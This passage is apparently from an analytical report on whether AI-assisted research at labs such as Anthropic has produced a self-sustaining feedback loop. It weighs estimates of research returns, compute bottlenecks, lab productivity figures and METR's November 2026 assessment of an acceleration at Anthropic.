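The average gain per point is probably below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and people's work is only part of research effort. If salaries make up a third of the cost of research, as one estimate for training models suggests, making that work four times as fast raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues expect that recent points have brought larger gains than earlier ones, which an average over all sixteen points would not show.

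The threshold is uncertain too. The table shows how it changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress, if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7 percent |

Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates for all four rates. At the highest of these, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. The calibration is therefore a reason to doubt that the loop was self-sustaining in September 2026, but it can't rule that out.

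### Returns to software research

The return to research matters even more if AI does all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI systems can replace every human researcher and that the number of chips stays fixed. As in Ord's version of Jones's model, the number of researchers then rises in proportion to software efficiency. Progress speeds up if doubling research effort more than doubles that efficiency, which means that a/b exceeds one.

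Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long AI software takes to become twice as efficient.

| Field | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 15 to 16 months |
| Translation | 4 to 6 months |
| The game of Go | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Running language models, per dollar | 3.6 months |

They gave most weight to language models and settled on an estimate of about six months. They concluded from this and the growth in the number of researchers that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the return above one.

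The return on AI software research is close to the threshold of one software doubling per doubling of researchers. If the number of researchers triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it doubles every 7.6 months. The return is then about 1.3 if software doubles every six months and 0.95, just below the threshold, if it doubles every eight. The full range of 5 to 14 months gives returns from 1.5 down to 0.5. In chip design, which Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than twenty times. Measured by transistor counts, the return was therefore about 5, but the feedback loop never closed because a chip with twice as many transistors did not replace twice as many engineers.

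The estimate measures progress only by gains in efficiency, and leaving out new abilities pushes it down. Eth and Davidson think new abilities may have been the larger part of progress. For instance, training on human feedback turned programs that predict text into useful assistants. The estimate also leaves out the large yearly growth in researchers' computing power, which pushes it up. If the extra computing power produced part of the progress, adding researchers alone would achieve less.

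### The dispute over computing power

How much less depends on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. If people and experiments are equally important and can partly replace each other, research might go about ten times as fast. If every idea needs a large experiment, research would speed up very little, because the new researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

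Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the September paper, had earlier tried to settle this by using data from AI companies to see how the use of researchers and computing power changed with their relative prices. A company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive. Experiments are certainly a large expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

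Forethought accepts that a fixed number of chips would slow progress but expects researchers to find ways around it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for finished models, so the same chips can run more experiments. Faster training could also shorten the months-long gap between model generations.

This reply is weaker if new methods help mainly in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In their most extreme illustration, a model's capability is its training computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further does nothing. They also give a less discouraging explanation, that researchers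 look for methods that work at large scale because they expect to have more chips next year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

In practice, the supply is growing, partly because better models bring in money. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. A wider loop through the market, like the one that sustained Moore's law, could therefore speed up AI research even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The wider loop would be slower than the software loop, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calibration.

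### Figures from the laboratories

Public benchmarks show that AI systems have become better at research tasks. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Such tests cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic points out, and measuring that requires data from inside the laboratories.

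Anthropic has published the most on this. The figures below come from its reports and stock market filing, except those in the last row, which come from interviews and informal polls of its staff.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude | Over 80 percent, May 2026 | Over 90 percent, September 2026 |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times, April to June 2026 | Over 45 times, July to September 2026 |
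| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent, February 2026 | 26 percent, August 2026 |
| Productivity gain that staff report | About 6 times, with Claude Mythos 5 | About 12 times, with the best internal model |

None of these measures progress directly. More code may include more unnecessary code, and The Decoder wrote that the real productivity gain behind the eightfold increase is unclear. The growth is also very uneven. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes a study by Anthropic's economists and outside academics in which engineers submitted code changes about five times as often as six months earlier.

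The 26 percent figure that Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* depends on what counts as leading. Leading includes work that Claude carries out under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. A system can lead a quarter of all tasks and still contribute little to the few discoveries that matter most.

OpenAI's figures are mixed. In July 2026 the company said the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the agents worth using, but not how much more the researchers discover with them. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models score much better elsewhere. If he is right, the models have improved faster at well-defined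 exercises than at the work that would close the loop.

The laboratories choose what to publish and how to define it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the evidence "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI.

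### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a more independent estimate on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models for free.

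The investigators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

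When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the doubling was not real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would mean that Anthropic's lead in real ability is larger than it looks.

METR is confident that faster scaling of training computing power did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says these could not explain how long it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the present acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from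 AI* reports that METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. That finding concerns a company whose supply of chips keeps growing, so it does not show what would happen if the supply stopped.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help competitors go faster. He accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*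 (2026) that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing at a value of $1.4 trillion. The company had a financial interest in appearing to accelerate, but also a reason to avoid appearing dangerous.

Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November, the company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. This threshold concerns how fast progress is, whereas the one used by Cunningham and colleagues concerns whether progress can keep accelerating.

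### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out step by step. (She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.)

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the doubling itself.

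Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make research two to three times as fast. They also use up the easy improvements sooner, and Cotra thinks that after several months they may have to work about ten times as fast to keep up the new pace. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

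The match is encouraging, but with different assumptions she could have reached quite different numbers. If labour supplied only a third of research effort, the researchers would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast, even before allowing for easy improvements running out. Informal polls are also weak evidence, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

The polls suggest that x has risen. Staff reported twice as large a gain from the newest internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If labour were the only input to research, this doubling would meet the 15 percent threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher on the index. If labour supplied a third of research effort, the gap would have to be below 1.5 points, which is a much harder condition to meet for models several months apart.

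Cotra writes in a subtitle that "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Both forecasts depend on whether the acceleration compounds, and a single doubling doesn't show that it will.

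### Why high automation does not imply a strong loop

A loop with a gain below one can still double the pace of progress. By METR's estimates, Anthropic's pace is 2 when the old pace is 1, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would therefore be about 1.2. If people and chips supply a steady 1.2 and the feedback amplifies it, the formula for adding up the rounds gives

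1.2 / (1 − k) = 2

so k is 0.4. With METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3, k is about 0.2 and 0.5. This is in the same region as the loop strength of just under 0.6 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, although both estimates rely on data from the same company.

The formula assumes that the feedback has already had its full effect. If only one round of feedback has taken effect so far, k would be 0.67, and it could be above one if most of the effect of the newest models is still to come. METR also found that AI's contribution was growing. Even if k stays below one, a rise would matter a great deal, since a k of 0.8 would multiply the pace by five.

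The share of work that AI does is weak evidence about k. A compiler translates every line of a program without human help, yet it can hardly improve itself. Writing code is only one part of AI research, and when Claude took it over at Anthropic, human review of the code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for people to answer, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and the share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 percent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

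AI may also speed up the parts of training that have the least room left to improve. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total cost falls by almost half, but another hundredfold improvement in the same process saves only about 1 percent of what remains. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the process that AI hasn't improved makes up most of the cost. They think AI will help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model.

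If the return to research were 0.95, as an eight-month doubling time for software implies, even a fully automated laboratory would start out very fast and then gradually slow down unless it got more chips.

People could also miss a loop that has crossed the threshold, because it may not look unusual at first. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the effects can build up only as quickly as improvements return in new models. With a gain of 1.2 per round and three months per round, an extra improvement needs at least eleven months to double. The usual measures of capability could rise smoothly during that time.

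Studying one company at a time could also miss the point at which the gain passes 1. Suppose that each of two laboratories has a gain of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from its competitor's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined gain is 1.1. Anthropic's redactions may keep this combined gain lower by withholding useful methods from competitors, but they also make the gain harder for outsiders to estimate.
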